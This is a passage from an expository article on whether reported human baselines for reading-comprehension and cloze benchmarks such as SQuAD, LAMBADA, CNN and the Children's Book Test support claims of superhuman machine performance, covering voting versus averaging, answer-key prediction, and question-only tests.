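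Declerck and colleagues conclude that there is no real evidence of superhuman performance. They add that, without results from a properly designed comparison, nobody can say that people are still better than the systems either. In 2023 ChatGPT, used without special training for the tasks, did so much worse than people (58 against 100 on one SuperGLUE task about cause and effect) that the researchers left it out. General-purpose systems have improved enormously since then, but the human scores in the paper date from 2016 to 2019.

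### What a low estimate is good for

Some researchers published human scores that they suspected were too low, which often didn't matter for their purposes. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, measured people on GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, and called the result a conservative estimate in the title. (The Muppets are language systems with names such as BERT and ELMo.) Their workers were not experts and had to learn each task from brief instructions and 20 examples. Even so, they averaged 87.1, above the best system's 83.9.

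The question was whether machines still had room to improve on the benchmark. If people with almost no preparation outscore the machines, people with more preparation would outscore them by more, so a low estimate of the human score is enough to show that machines still have room to improve.

Passing a deliberately low estimate of human performance doesn't show that a machine performs as well as people do. Yet the estimate is still labelled "human" in the ranking, and by 2023 the human entry on GLUE ranked 23rd. The 2015 human score on the Children's Book Test had the same limitation.

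### One reader or a committee

Several of these baselines come from votes, and a vote can differ a great deal from the people who cast it. Suppose five people answer yes/no questions. Each is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent, meaning that one person's mistake on a question makes nobody else's more likely. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

| Number of people who are right | Probability |
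|---|---|
| All five | 0.85⁵ = 0.444 |
| Exactly four | 5 × 0.85⁴ × 0.15 = 0.392 |
| Exactly three | 10 × 0.85³ × 0.15² = 0.138 |
| Three or more | 0.973 |

Averaging the human test-takers' scores gives a human baseline of 85%, while scoring their majority answer to each question gives 97%. Whether a machine that scores 92% is above human level therefore depends on which method is used.

On ReCoRD, if 91.7% were the accuracy of single readers and their errors were again independent, a majority of five would be right about 99.5% of the time, well above the best system's score of 96.4.

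Real errors are not independent, however. People misread the same ambiguous sentences, and they all lose a point when the answer key is wrong. Suppose the five people still average 85%, but all of them are marked wrong on the same tenth of the questions. Each must then be right on 94.4% of the other questions. The majority vote is right on almost all of those, so the committee scores about 90% overall. How much voting helps depends on how much people's errors overlap, which can only be measured from their individual answers. On MultiRC, the vote of four native speakers scored only 81.8, which suggests that they shared many errors.

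An average describes a typical reader and a vote describes a group. Either is a reasonable measure, but a comparison should treat people and programs the same way, and the one in January 2018 did not. Alibaba's winning entry was an ensemble of several models, while the human score came from one crowdworker at a time. A single copy of the model scored 79.2, three points below people. The mismatch matters less for WiC, the only task in the table above where people were ahead. Their score was an average, and a vote would probably have widened their lead.

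### Which people?

IBM's Deep Blue played chess against Garry Kasparov, and its Watson system played *Jeopardy!* against Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the best players the quiz show had seen. Human scores on reading tests, by contrast, have usually come from whoever signed up for the work. In other cases they have come from 15 volunteers, from the better half of a trained group of crowdworkers, or from a paper's authors.

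*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, the 2026 proposal described earlier, would use a large, representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. That gives "human level" a definite meaning, but it sets a fairly low bar, because such a sample includes people who read slowly and reluctantly or who are working in a second language. An average can also hide large differences between people. If half the adults in a sample score 95% on a test and the other half score 75%, the average is 85%. A machine that scores 88% would beat that average but still do worse than half the adults in the sample.

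Publishing the whole spread of scores would avoid this. Researchers could then report that a machine did better than, say, 50% of the adults tested, and readers could decide whether to call that human level. Declerck and colleagues recommend releasing the individual answers so that anyone can work out the scores of the best and worst participants, or recalculate the baseline by a different method.

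An expert is the natural standard for some tasks. The WiC task is to decide whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, which dictionary makers do professionally. The people who set its human baseline were not dictionary makers and had no list of senses to work from. Their score of 80% reflects how well ordinary speakers do, so we can't use it to judge whether a machine at 77.7% is close to the best that anyone can do.

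Whether careless mistakes should count in the human score depends on the question. If an insurance company wants to know whether a program can replace the staff who read its claim letters, the staff's tired and hurried mistakes belong in the comparison, because the company pays for those too. If the question is whether machines understand text as well as people do, such mistakes distort the comparison, because a person who marks the wrong line at the end of a long shift has not misunderstood the paragraph as a weak reader would. For that question, the most useful standard is a reader who has practised the format, has enough time and has a reason to try. Miller and colleagues come closest to this standard in their work on SQuAD, where people and the best machine tied.

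### What a report should state

Recent reporting standards call for most of the details that readers lacked in 2018. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets a standard for the reports developers publish about their models. It covers tests of chemical and biological knowledge, but its rules for human baselines would suit a reading test equally well. A report should give the number of participants, their qualifications, how the evaluators recruited them, and the test conditions, including what resources people could use. It should justify using a human score that is neither an average nor the same kind of summary as the machine's, and mention any differences between the tests given to people and to the machine. A developer with no human baseline must explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible, and offer another point of comparison.

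Under these rules, anyone reporting SQuAD results in 2018 would have had to disclose that machine answers were checked against more reference answers than human answers were. Anyone reporting BoolQ results would have had to mention that people answered 3% of the questions. Comparing an average with a vote would have broken the rule about summaries.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three spring 2025 reports on leading models with the standard and found noticeable gaps in the reports. It also suggests that developers could close many of these gaps with little effort by copying what their competitors already do well. The comparison covers the whole standard, so it is only indirect evidence about human baselines, and all three reports came out before the standard did.

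Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 academic benchmarks and found that researchers rarely carried out statistical tests. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without formal peer review. Bean and colleagues also offer a checklist that benchmark makers can publish as an appendix, explaining any items they skip.

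## Can a machine beat people by predicting the answer key?

Better pay and more time would improve the human scores, but people and machines would still be marked against the same answer key. When several words fit a gap equally well, they have to guess which one the author wrote to get the point.

### The best score anyone could get

Imagine that many authors each had to fill the same gap. Let *p*(*w* | *c*) be the share of them who would write the word *w* in the context *c*. A system that knew these shares exactly would always give the most common word, and its accuracy over a whole test would be

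best possible accuracy = average over contexts *c* of max*w* *p*(*w* | *c*),

where max*w* picks out the largest share in each context. Nobody can expect to do better than this without having seen the answers, however well they understand the text.

Suppose 60% of authors would fill the gap in "She climbed ___ the boat" with "in" and 40% with "into". A reader who finds both acceptable and picks each half the time scores 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 50%. A system that always answers "in" scores 60%. Its ten-point lead comes entirely from knowing which word is more common. Even a reader who chose "in" 60% of the time, as authors do, would score only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%. This may be how language models came to beat people on the prepositions of the Children's Book Test.

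The predictor's advantage disappears when the story leaves only one possible word. If 99% of authors would write "clock", a careful reader and a perfect predictor both answer "clock".

One could also mark a system against the answers of many readers instead of one author. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) compares models' predictions with people's answers on 3,085 unfinished sentences, each completed by at least 100 people. For "He hated bees and feared encountering a ___", the most common answers were "hive", "swarm" and "bee". Larger models matched people's answers better than smaller ones did. But where about three in four people gave the same word, the best model gave that word a probability of only about 0.25. This shows that predicting text and answering as people do are separate skills, though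 these were small research models, so the figure is weak evidence about the best current systems.

### People against language models at guessing the next word

Ordinary text is full of gaps that several words could fill, so a good predictor should have a large advantage there. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) tested this with a game in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*. Players worked through a piece of text from the web, guessing each token and seeing the right answer before guessing the next. Tokens are the units in which language models process text, often whole words but sometimes only parts of words.

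Sixty people made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right on average. GPT-3 got 56%. Even GPT-Neo-125M, which has less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), did better than all of them. Practice hardly helped. Seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, still scored between 26% and 32%.

The gap shrank considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, so part of it came from the unfamiliar units. In a second game, 54 people judged how likely one possible next token was compared with another, and they did worse than the smallest version of GPT-2. This was probably partly because people find it hard to put numbers on their confidence. Some players also found the scoring hard to understand.

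GPT-2 wrote less coherent text than people do, so its success at prediction can't mean it had a better command of language. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one sensible continuation, but a predictor does better by knowing all the plausible ones and how common each is. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the models' greater general knowledge may explain the result, and that a good predictor may still plan badly.

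The models have since moved further ahead. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, attribute their lead to two kinds of memory. One is memory of the training text. An English-speaking child has encountered at most about 100 million words by the age of 12, while the model Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion. Given "Elvis Presley was born in the city of ___", such a model is likely to answer "Tupelo". Many readers couldn't supply the name but would easily understand the completed sentence.

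The other advantage is memory of the passage itself. A model can retrieve a name from thousands of words earlier, while a person reading a long Russian novel may have forgotten the character. This advantage has more to do with comprehension than the first does, because keeping track of the characters is part of reading a novel well.

Psychologists use word predictions to explain how long people spend reading each word. Until about 2022, models that predicted text better also explained these reading times better. Oh and Linzen report that the relationship then reversed, and better predictors explained reading times less well, because the newest models predict many words far better than people do.

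### A score above the ceiling

The faulty CNN questions give machines another way to gain points. Chen and colleagues sorted the 100 questions from their hand check by what a reader would need in order to answer them, and then looked at which ones their own two programs got right:

| What the question requires | Questions | Classifier right | Neural network right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the words around the gap with the same words in the passage | 13 | 13 | 13 |
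| Recognising a paraphrase in one sentence | 41 | 32 | 39 |
| Using a partial clue | 19 | 14 | 17 |
| Combining several sentences | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Cannot be answered: the software confused who was who | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Ambiguous or very hard | 17 | 2 | 1 |
| All | 100 | 66 | 74 |

Only two questions needed more than one sentence of the passage. That helps to explain why the classifier, a program of a conventional kind, did so well. For each name in the passage it used eight kinds of hand-made feature:

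- whether the name occurs in the passage;
- whether it occurs in the question;
- how often it occurs in the passage;
- where it first occurs;
- whether the one or two words on either side of it match those around the gap;
- how close it stands to the other words of the question;
- whether it shares a sentence with a verb or another name from the question;
- whether it has the same grammatical links to other words as the gap has.

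On the full test of 3,198 questions, the classifier scored 67.9%, higher than any neural network in the paper that introduced the test. The neural network from the table scored 73.6%, and an ensemble of five such networks scored 77.6%.

The last two groups in the table make up the 25 bad questions that put the estimated ceiling at about 75%. The ensemble scored 2.6 points above that. The simplest explanation is that the estimate is rough. With 100 questions, its standard error is 4.3 points, so the true share of sound questions could easily be between 67% and 83%. The researchers also had to judge which questions were too hard, and someone else might have judged differently.

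But the classifier also got six of the bad questions right, and the network got four. A passage contains 26 names on average, so blind guessing would be right about once in 25 tries. The programs probably guessed better than that because they had learned what the answers tend to be like. For instance, the missing name comes from a summary of the article, so it's likely to be one that the article mentions often. When the researchers removed the feature that counts mentions, the classifier lost more than three points on the development questions.

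The questions that aren't sound can decide a comparison with people. The network matched the answer key on 70 of the 75 sound questions and 4 of the others, for a score of 74. Suppose a person matched it on 72 of the sound questions and, by guessing blindly, one of the others. The person would have read better but scored only 73. Even someone who got all 75 sound questions right would score only 76 with one lucky guess. If the sample is typical, that is less than the ensemble's 77.6% on the full test.

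In general, let *u* be the share of questions that have no findable answer, *a* a reader's accuracy on the sound questions and *g* the reader's accuracy on the rest. Then

score = (1 − *u*) × *a* + *u* × *g*.

Comprehension raises *a*, while familiarity with the answer key can raise *g*. People who take the test without training have little chance to become familiar with the key. If the errors in the key are random, nobody can learn them, and they lower the scores of people and machines about equally. But the CNN errors come from the same software that prepared 380,298 training questions. If that software mixes up the people named in the articles in regular ways, a system can learn to give the wrong answer that the key contains, while a person who understands the article gives the right answer and loses the point.

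If a score is reliably above what a perfect reader could get, the extra points have to come from luck, knowledge of the key or having seen the answers, so the score isn't evidence of exceptional reading.

### Letting people choose the passages

A test maker can reduce the guesswork by keeping only passages where readers identify the author's word. Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016) did this in *The LAMBADA dataset* with passages from unpublished novels. Each passage has about five sentences, and the reader has to supply the last word without a list of candidates.

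They first removed every passage for which any of four simple language models gave the right word a probability of 0.00175 or more. One person then tried to guess the word from the whole passage, followed by a second if the first succeeded. If both succeeded, up to ten others saw only the last sentence and had three guesses each. The passage stayed only if none of these others found the word. About one passage in 25 survived, which left 10,022.

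People had to match the author's word exactly. Paperno and colleagues considered accepting synonyms, but judging which ones fit would have required several more readers per passage, and the first step alone involved more than 200,000 passages.

The first reader found the word in about 15% of the passages. The second found it in somewhat more than half of those, which means many of the first reader's successes must have been lucky or unusually clever. Two successes could also be luck, so a third reader would probably miss some of the passages that both got right.

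Chu, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Broad Context Language Modeling as Reading Comprehension*, tested that third reader, a single native English speaker who got 86 of 100 LAMBADA passages right. Later papers cite this 86% as human performance on LAMBADA. Its standard error is 3.5 points, which doesn't include variation between readers. The same person got 36 right on 100 unfiltered passages.

### Knowing what kind of word to look for

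Selecting the passages for LAMBADA introduced its own patterns in the answers. The answer appears in the passage in more than 80% of LAMBADA, compared with less than 15% of the passages first shown to people, and nearly half the answers are names. Picking a random capitalised word from the passage got 7.3% right, while the best language model in the original paper got 0.1%.

Chu and colleagues trained programs on 1.6 million questions similar to LAMBADA's. The programs could only choose words from the passage, and they reached 49.0% on LAMBADA. On the unselected passages, their best program got 9.3%, while an ordinary LSTM language model, which had scored zero on LAMBADA, got 21.9%. The 49.0% therefore depended heavily on how the test makers had chosen the passages.

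Later models also gained from the format's requirement that the answer end the text. In one passage a character says "I can make it there on my own," and the missing word is the name Shane. GPT-2 answered "but", which could continue the sentence though not end it. Radford and colleagues found that most of GPT-2's errors were of this kind. When they blocked very common words such as "but", its score rose from 52.7% to 63.2%.

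*Validating Large Language Models with ReLM* (2022) tested the same model on 500 of the questions with different limits on its answers, without retraining it between tests. GPT-2 got 41.6% when it could give any word, 56.6% when it had to choose a word from the passage, 65% when the word had to end the text, and 71% when very common words were excluded as well. Adamson and Song (2025), in *Replicating ReLM Results*, repeated the experiment with the smallest GPT-2 on 100 questions and found a rise from 35% to 48%, smaller than the original's rise from 27% to 52% for that version.

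GPT-3 could pick up the format from solved examples placed before the question, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports a gain of ten points from them. The table shows what this kind of help did for several models:

| | Without help | With help | Kind of help |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (2016–2017) | 0% | 9.2% | Only less common words from the passage |
| GPT-2 (2019) | 52.7% | 63.2% | Very common words blocked |
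| GPT-3 (2020) | 76.2% | 86.4% | Solved examples |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (2022) | 76.6% | 87.2% | Solved examples |
| One human reader (2017) | | 86% | Knew the format |

The last model comes from *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022). It and GPT-3 both passed the human estimate only when given solved examples, and their margins were far smaller than the estimate's standard error. Google's U-PaLM reached 80.5% without examples, according to *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (2022).

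The gains from examples are legitimate. The human reader knew that the answer was a single word at the end of the text, and the examples made the comparison fairer by giving the models the same information. The gains also show that the lower scores without examples underestimated how well the models could follow the passages.

But the published scores aren't fully comparable, because OpenAI used its own version of the test. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021), the model T0 scored 27.8% on the official version and 40.5% on OpenAI's. The same paper cites an estimate that 57% of the test passages were in GPT-3's training data, although *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* found that this had a negligible effect on the score. Researchers still use the test to compare new designs, such as the type of recurrent memory in *Voltic* (2026).

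### When a good guess requires the story

Paperno and colleagues argue that word prediction can test almost any aspect of understanding, and some of their passages support this claim. In one, a woman says she was afraid of losing her baby. The man says he was scared too, which surprises her, since they hadn't planned the baby. He replies, "Do you honestly think that I would want you to have a ___?" The answer is "miscarriage", which doesn't appear in the passage. To find it, a reader has to work out what the woman's surprise implies about the man and why he is hurt. Grammar also helps, because "a" rules out "abortion".

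Chu and colleagues labelled their 100 passages by the kinds of understanding each required. On passages that only required keeping track of who was speaking, their program scored 84% and the human reader scored 100%. On passages that called for outside knowledge, such as the fact that explosions are noisy, the scores were 21% and 88%. On those that required working out what a pronoun or similar expression referred to, they were 38% and 90%. So in 2017 the gap between the program and the person was mostly in the passages that demanded more understanding.

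Knowing the format can't explain how later models closed that gap. The LSTM in the table could choose only from the less common words of the passage, and it got just 9.2%. Always choosing the most frequent of those words gets 11.7%. Under similar rules, GPT-2 got 71%. Such rules remove bad answers, but the model still has to pick the right word from those that remain. Apart from whatever the models memorized in training, most of the improvement since the LSTM must come from better use of the text.

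A correct prediction is therefore better evidence of comprehension when the story determines the missing word. A system that reliably finds such a word, as in the "miscarriage" passage, has very probably used the story. A one-point lead over the human reader on LAMBADA is much weaker evidence. That reader missed 14 passages, some perhaps through carelessness. On others, the first two readers may have been lucky, and a different word may have fitted just as well. To gain points on those, a machine has to guess which word the novelist wrote.

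## What does a cloze score show about a human reader?

A child who can restore most of the missing words in a story can usually say what happened in it. Teachers who use cloze tests rely on this, and so does anyone who takes a machine's score on the Children's Book Test as a measure of comprehension. Researchers have studied the connection in people since the 1950s, and it holds fairly well, but partly for reasons that don't apply to machines.

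### Why schools accepted the cloze test

Taylor's first cloze tests, in 1953, measured how readable a text was. In *"Cloze" readability scores as indices of individual differences in comprehension and aptitude*, Taylor (1957) examined whether the number of words a reader restored could also measure differences between readers. In the 1960s, other researchers gave people both a cloze test and a standard reading test and found correlations from 0.25 to 0.95, most of them moderate to high. A correlation of 1 would mean that one score predicts the other perfectly, and a correlation of 0 would mean that it doesn't help predict the other.

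John Bormuth worked out how cloze scores correspond to scores on comprehension tests. A reader who restored about 45% of the deleted words would typically score 75% on a comprehension test, and one who restored a little over half would score 90%. So a reader can understand nearly everything in a text and still get a cloze score that would be a failing mark on most exams. Bormuth could not have established this from cloze scores alone.

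Cloze tests were also convenient. Kleijn (2018) points out in *Clozing in on readability* that it is hard to ask even ten intelligent questions about a 300-word text. Deleting every fifth word gives about sixty gaps.

### Do readers need more than one sentence?

Critics have long argued that most gaps test only grammar and vocabulary. In the story about Anna and the key, anyone who knows English can complete "Before he went ___ locked the flour store" without reading the rest. But to choose "both" over "all" in "Anna was sorry for them ___", the reader has to know that "them" means the pedlar and his goose.

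In 1982 Timothy Shanahan, Michael Kamil and Aileen Tobin compared people's cloze scores on intact passages with their scores on passages whose sentences were in scrambled order. If readers had to connect the sentences to restore the missing words, scrambling should have lowered their scores. It made little difference, and the researchers concluded that cloze tests do not measure how well readers connect sentences.

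But scrambling alone can't settle the question, because it changes the order of the sentences without removing any. A reader of a scrambled version of Anna's story could still find the sentence in which she puts the key in the clock.

Kleijn reports two studies in which defenders of cloze tests analysed the gaps. James Dean Brown found in 1983 that 56 to 70% of the gaps in standard cloze tests were words that tie a text together, such as pronouns. Jon Jonz found in 1994 that an average of 32% of gaps required information from beyond the sentence. The second figure is probably lower because some words that refer back to an earlier sentence, like the "he" who locked the flour store, are still easy to restore from the sentence they appear in.

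In an experiment, the language-testing researcher Jonathan Trace varied how much context native English speakers saw and classified each gap by how much they needed to restore the missing word consistently. Trace reports that recent work has found increasing evidence that readers can draw on information from other sentences to fill gaps.

A cloze score depends heavily on which words are deleted. A test that deletes every fifth word can start at any of five words, and each starting point produces a different set of gaps. Kleijn cites a study by O'Toole and King in which 556 people got significantly different scores on the same text depending on the starting point. In 1985 Lyle Bachman instead chose as many gaps as possible that seemed to require information from other clauses or sentences to fill. But when Jonz reclassified Bachman's gaps, the results differed significantly from Bachman's.

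More recent tests with selected gaps have done well. Gellert and Elbro (2013), in *Cloze tests may be quick, but are they dirty?*, chose gaps that readers could fill only if they understood the ideas in the text. They tested 204 Danish adults, and scores on the ten-minute cloze test correlated 0.84 with scores on a half-hour test of ordinary questions. Vocabulary and decoding, the skill of turning print into words, accounted for only a small part of this correlation. *Cloze testing for comprehension assessment* (2019) describes a test that combines selected gaps with deletion at intervals and accepts any answer with the right meaning. When 2,926 Dutch secondary school students took the test, it was as reliable and valid as standardised reading tests, and sometimes more so.

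A cloze test can measure understanding across sentences if someone chooses the gaps for that purpose. In the Children's Book Test, a program chose the gaps by word type instead.

### Gaps chosen by teachers

In *Large-scale Cloze Test Dataset Created by Teachers*, Xie, Lai and colleagues (2017) tested machines on a cloze test of the selected kind. Their benchmark, CLOTH, has 99,433 questions from English exams that teachers wrote for Chinese middle-school and high-school students. Each gap has four options, all of them grammatical unless the question is about grammar. In one passage, a new secretary arrives early and finds nobody there. She thinks, "I am the ___ to arrive," and the options are "last", "second", "third" and "first".

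The human score came from crowdworkers who answered 3,000 of the questions with the whole passage in front of them. Other answers came from crowdworkers who saw only one sentence. The best program was a language model trained on a billion words of other text.

| Text shown | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 71.3% | 69.5% |
| Three sentences | | 70.7% |
| Whole passage | 85.9% | |

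The program scored nearly as well as people when both had a single sentence. Seeing the rest of the passage raised people's score by 14.6 points, while two more sentences raised the program's by only 1.2. Xie and colleagues limited the program to three sentences to save computing time, so the two gains aren't strictly comparable. But three sentences would have been enough to answer many of the questions it missed, including the one about Nancy.

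Even on this test, people who saw only one sentence answered 71.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% for blind guessing. Crowdworkers labelled 3,000 questions and marked only about 22% as needing information from elsewhere in the passage. Most of these gaps, too, could be filled from a single sentence, as critics of cloze testing had said, but the rest were enough to separate people's scores from the program's.

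Xie and colleagues also generated a version of the test automatically, with gaps in random places and random words as the wrong options. A simple neural network trained on these questions got 81.5% of them right. The same type of network, trained on the teachers' questions, got only 48.4% of those right.

These results show what language models could do in 2017. Later models can take in whole passages. On LAMBADA, where the last sentence alone is not enough to predict the missing word, GPT-3 matched the one human reader researchers had tested.

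### Understanding a story or continuing it

Two groups introducing their own reading tests in 2016 raised a different objection to the Children's Book Test. Onishi, Wang and colleagues wrote that it "tests story completion rather than reading comprehension" (*Who did What*, 2016). Stories take surprising turns, so a reader can understand every sentence and still be unable to tell what comes next. If the last sentence of Anna's story were "She gave the pedlar the ___", the answer might be the bread, the basket or the jug.

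*NewsQA* similarly describes the Children's Book Test as word prediction. It says comprehension is probably necessary for this task but may not be sufficient, and suggests that other mechanisms may matter more.

Onishi and colleagues built their test from pairs of news articles about the same events. One article is the passage, and the question is the opening sentence of the other with a person's name removed. In one example, the reader has to work out who will receive President Eduardo Frei's mandate. The passage mentions Chile's president-elect, Ricardo Lagos, who is the answer. The passage covers the event in the question, so the reader doesn't have to guess what happens next.

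Two people answered 84 of 100 of these questions correctly, and the researchers suggest that unpredictable stories may be why people score lower, about 82%, on names in the Children's Book Test. The comparison doesn't support this. The 84% has a standard error of 3.7 points, so a two-point difference means little. The new test also offers only two to five names, which makes guessing easier. If *s* is the score and *c* the score from blind guessing, a common correction is

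(*s* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

Blind guessing scores 32% on the new test and 10% on the old one. Corrected for guessing, the human scores are 76% on the new test and 80% on the old one, so people did no worse on the stories.

The objection still holds for some questions, but probably for a minority of those on names and nouns. The 2015 volunteers did much better on both kinds when they could read the preceding sentences, so the earlier text often determines the answer.

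### Passing a reading test without reading

Ordinary comprehension questions are also flawed, because people can answer many of them without the passage. Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues (1990) showed this for the American college entrance exam in *Answering reading comprehension items without passages on the SAT*. In two experiments with 197 college students, students scored well above chance without the passages. Coleman and colleagues (2010) tried the same with the Nelson–Denny Reading Test, which psychologists use to diagnose reading disorders in adults. College students got 44 to 47% of the questions right, when guessing would have given 20%. They did better on science than on the humanities, perhaps because they already knew some of the science.

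Powers and Wilson (1993), in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, asked students how they answered questions without the passages. Students most often chose answers that agreed with the other questions or used the whole set of questions to work out the missing passage's theme. Education Week (1994) reported that the 350 students in this study beat chance but did worse than 10,000 others who had read the passages, by as much as 21 percentage points on some questions.

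Roy Freedle and Irene Kostin of the Educational Testing Service, which develops the SAT, defended the exam by using 65 features of its passages and questions to predict how hard each question was for people who had the passage. The passage features sometimes explained more than half the variation in difficulty, and the question features explained little. The critics replied in *The SAT Reading Task in Question* that students' scores with and without the passages were highly correlated. In a later study of the revised exam, *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I*, researchers judged more than 60% of the questions flawed.

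Both sides can be right, because people who can answer a question without the passage may still use the passage when they have it. That would explain why the passage's features affect how hard the question is. But a correct answer to such a question is weak evidence that the reader used the passage.

Questions that can be answered without reading the passage can affect the diagnosis of reading disorders. In the Gray Oral Reading Test, the examiner used to read out multiple-choice questions after a child had read a passage aloud. Janice Keenan and Rebecca Betjemann found in 2006 that people who had not seen the passages did better than chance on 56 of the 65 questions. Children with reading disorders did as well as other children on the questions that didn't depend on the passage, so the test could miss their difficulties. The publisher has since switched to open-ended questions, which ensure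 that the answers depend on the passage, according to PAR's *GORT-5* page.

### Why the correlation doesn't carry over to machines

In the SAT experiments, students who did well without the passages tended to have high verbal scores on the exam. Questions that don't require reading can still separate strong readers from weak ones, because strong readers tend to know more words and facts. Likewise, people who are good at filling cloze gaps that require only grammar and vocabulary are usually good at following a long story, so even these gaps give some indication of that ability.

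The correlation can also come from decoding, a skill that machines don't need. In *Reading Comprehension Tests Vary in the Skills They Assess*, Keenan, Betjemann and Olson (2008) gave 510 children aged 8 to 18 several reading tests, including a cloze test with passages of one or two sentences. Its correlations with the other tests ranged from 0.45 to 0.70. Decoding and listening comprehension together explained 61% of the variation in cloze scores. Decoding alone accounted for 32 percentage points and listening comprehension alone for 7, while the remaining 22 or so could be due to either.

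Keenan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an item in which a painting is too enormous and the speaker doesn't feel like arguing about the ___. The answer is "size". A child who can't read "enormous" will probably say "painting", and gets no credit for having connected the two sentences. They blame the short passages more than the cloze format, because a test in which children matched single sentences to pictures showed the same pattern. A language model receives its text in digital form and doesn't have to decode printed words, so the skill that best explains differences between young readers' scores on this test can't explain differences between programs' scores.

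Among the 204 Danish adults who took both tests, the scores had a correlation of 0.84. A similar person who scores one standard deviation above average on the cloze test should score about 0.84 standard deviations above average on the other test, with a typical error of √(1 − 0.84²) = 0.54 standard deviations. This correlation can't be used to predict a program's score on the other test, because a program's abilities may be related quite differently.

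Cloze scores meant something different for the programs of 2015 and 2016 than they do for human readers. The LSTM beat people on prepositions but fell far behind them on names, a combination one would hardly expect in a fluent reader. The BookTest ensemble could only point to a word in the passage, while a child who restored as many nouns could probably retell the story.

To find out what a cloze score means for machines, researchers would have to give many systems both cloze tests and other comprehension tests, as they did with people. They would have to repeat this whenever the type of system or its training changed, because training on one kind of question can raise scores on it without improving much else.

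Onishi and colleagues provide a small comparison of this sort, though only between two cloze tests. On the CNN questions, a program called the Gated-Attention Reader scored 74% and Chen's neural network scored 73%. On the researchers' new questions, also from news articles, the Gated-Attention Reader scored 57% and Chen's network scored 64%. The researchers attribute the change to the Gated-Attention Reader's use of how often each name occurs in the passage. This had helped on the CNN questions, but they had removed enough questions from their own test that choosing the most frequent name was no better than guessing.

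## Can the questions be answered without reading the passage?

Both students and programs can answer many exam questions without the passage. Researchers measure how many with a partial-input test, in which they hide part of the input, such as the passage, and see how far the program's score falls. If a program gets half the answers right without the passage, its ordinary score is weaker evidence of reading comprehension than it seems.

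A program trained on complete questions may do badly without the passage just because it has never seen a question with the passage missing. Researchers therefore usually remove the passage from the training questions too, train a new copy of the program on what remains, and test that copy. This copy can learn any dataset regularity in the remaining text, meaning a statistical pattern that predicts the answer without the understanding the question was meant to test.

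### How much the question gives away

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, tried this on several of the benchmarks described so far. For the question-only version, they replaced each passage with random words and scattered the candidate answers among them, since their programs could only pick words from the passage. For the passage-only version, they paired each passage with a randomly chosen question. They used the Gated-Attention Reader for the cloze tests and QANet, a design that then led the SQuAD ranking, for SQuAD:

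| Benchmark | Question and passage | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, names | 74.9% | 50.6% | 40.8% |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | 70.7% | 54.0% | 36.7% |
| CNN | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
| Who did What | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% |
| SQuAD, exact match | 70.7% | 0.6% | 10.9% |

The program correctly filled in half of the missing names in the children's books without being given the story, and two in five without the sentence that contained the gap. Part of the reason is that the right name tends to be a frequent one. Always choosing the most frequent candidate is right 33.5% of the time.

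People can guess these words too. From the gap sentence alone, the 2015 volunteers got 52.0% of the names and 64.4% of the nouns, about the same as the program on names and ten points higher on nouns. Reading the passage raised their scores by 30 points on names and 17 on nouns, compared with 24 and 17 for the program. So a high question-only score shows that the answers are easy to guess, not that the program worked differently from a person.

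These scores also give a lower limit on how well a system did where guessing failed. Let *f* be its score with everything and *q* the score without the passage. The share of questions missed without the passage is 1 − *q*. Even if all the errors in the full score fall on those questions, the system still gets at least

(*f* − *q*) / (1 − *q*)

of them right once it has the passage. For names this is (0.749 − 0.506) / 0.494, or 49%. The same calculation for the volunteers gives 62%. (For nouns the figures are 36% and 48%.) The program was behind people on the questions that needed the passage, but it was clearly using the passage.

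Kaushik and Lipton also tested how much of the passage a program needed. They gave a version of the 2015 Memory Network either all 20 sentences or only the last one:

| Missing word | All 20 sentences | Last sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 22.6% | 22.8% |
| Common noun | 31.6% | 24.8% |
| Verb | 48.8% | 45.0% |
| Preposition | 34.1% | 37.9% |

The network did about as well with only the last sentence as with the whole passage, except on nouns. But it did worse on names than always choosing the most frequent candidate. It got so little out of the passage that losing 19 sentences hardly mattered. The BookTest ensemble got 78.4% of the names right, and these figures don't suggest that it could have done so from one sentence. Kaushik and Lipton state in their abstract that only the last sentence is needed for similar accuracy, but in their discussion they limit this to "some models".

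"How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?" describes CNN and SQuAD as better built than the other tests it examined. CNN replaces names with codes, which probably made guessing harder. Who did What keeps the real names, and a program given the article without the question scored 52.2%, compared with about 32% for blind guessing. SQuAD answers are marked in the paragraph, so a program without the paragraph cannot know which words to mark.

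SQuAD questions are fairly hard to answer without the passage. *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that four OLMo models, whose training data is public, answered between 2.4% and 5.8% of them correctly without it. On the second version of SQuAD, the models scored between 52% and 56%, but they had been instructed to reply "unanswerable" where appropriate, which is the right answer to about half the questions in the part of the benchmark used for testing. A model could therefore get about half of those questions right without the passage by always giving that reply.

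However, a partial-input test can detect only one kind of fault. The CNN dataset did well on it, although Chen and colleagues had judged a quarter of their CNN sample unsound.

### Endings that give themselves away

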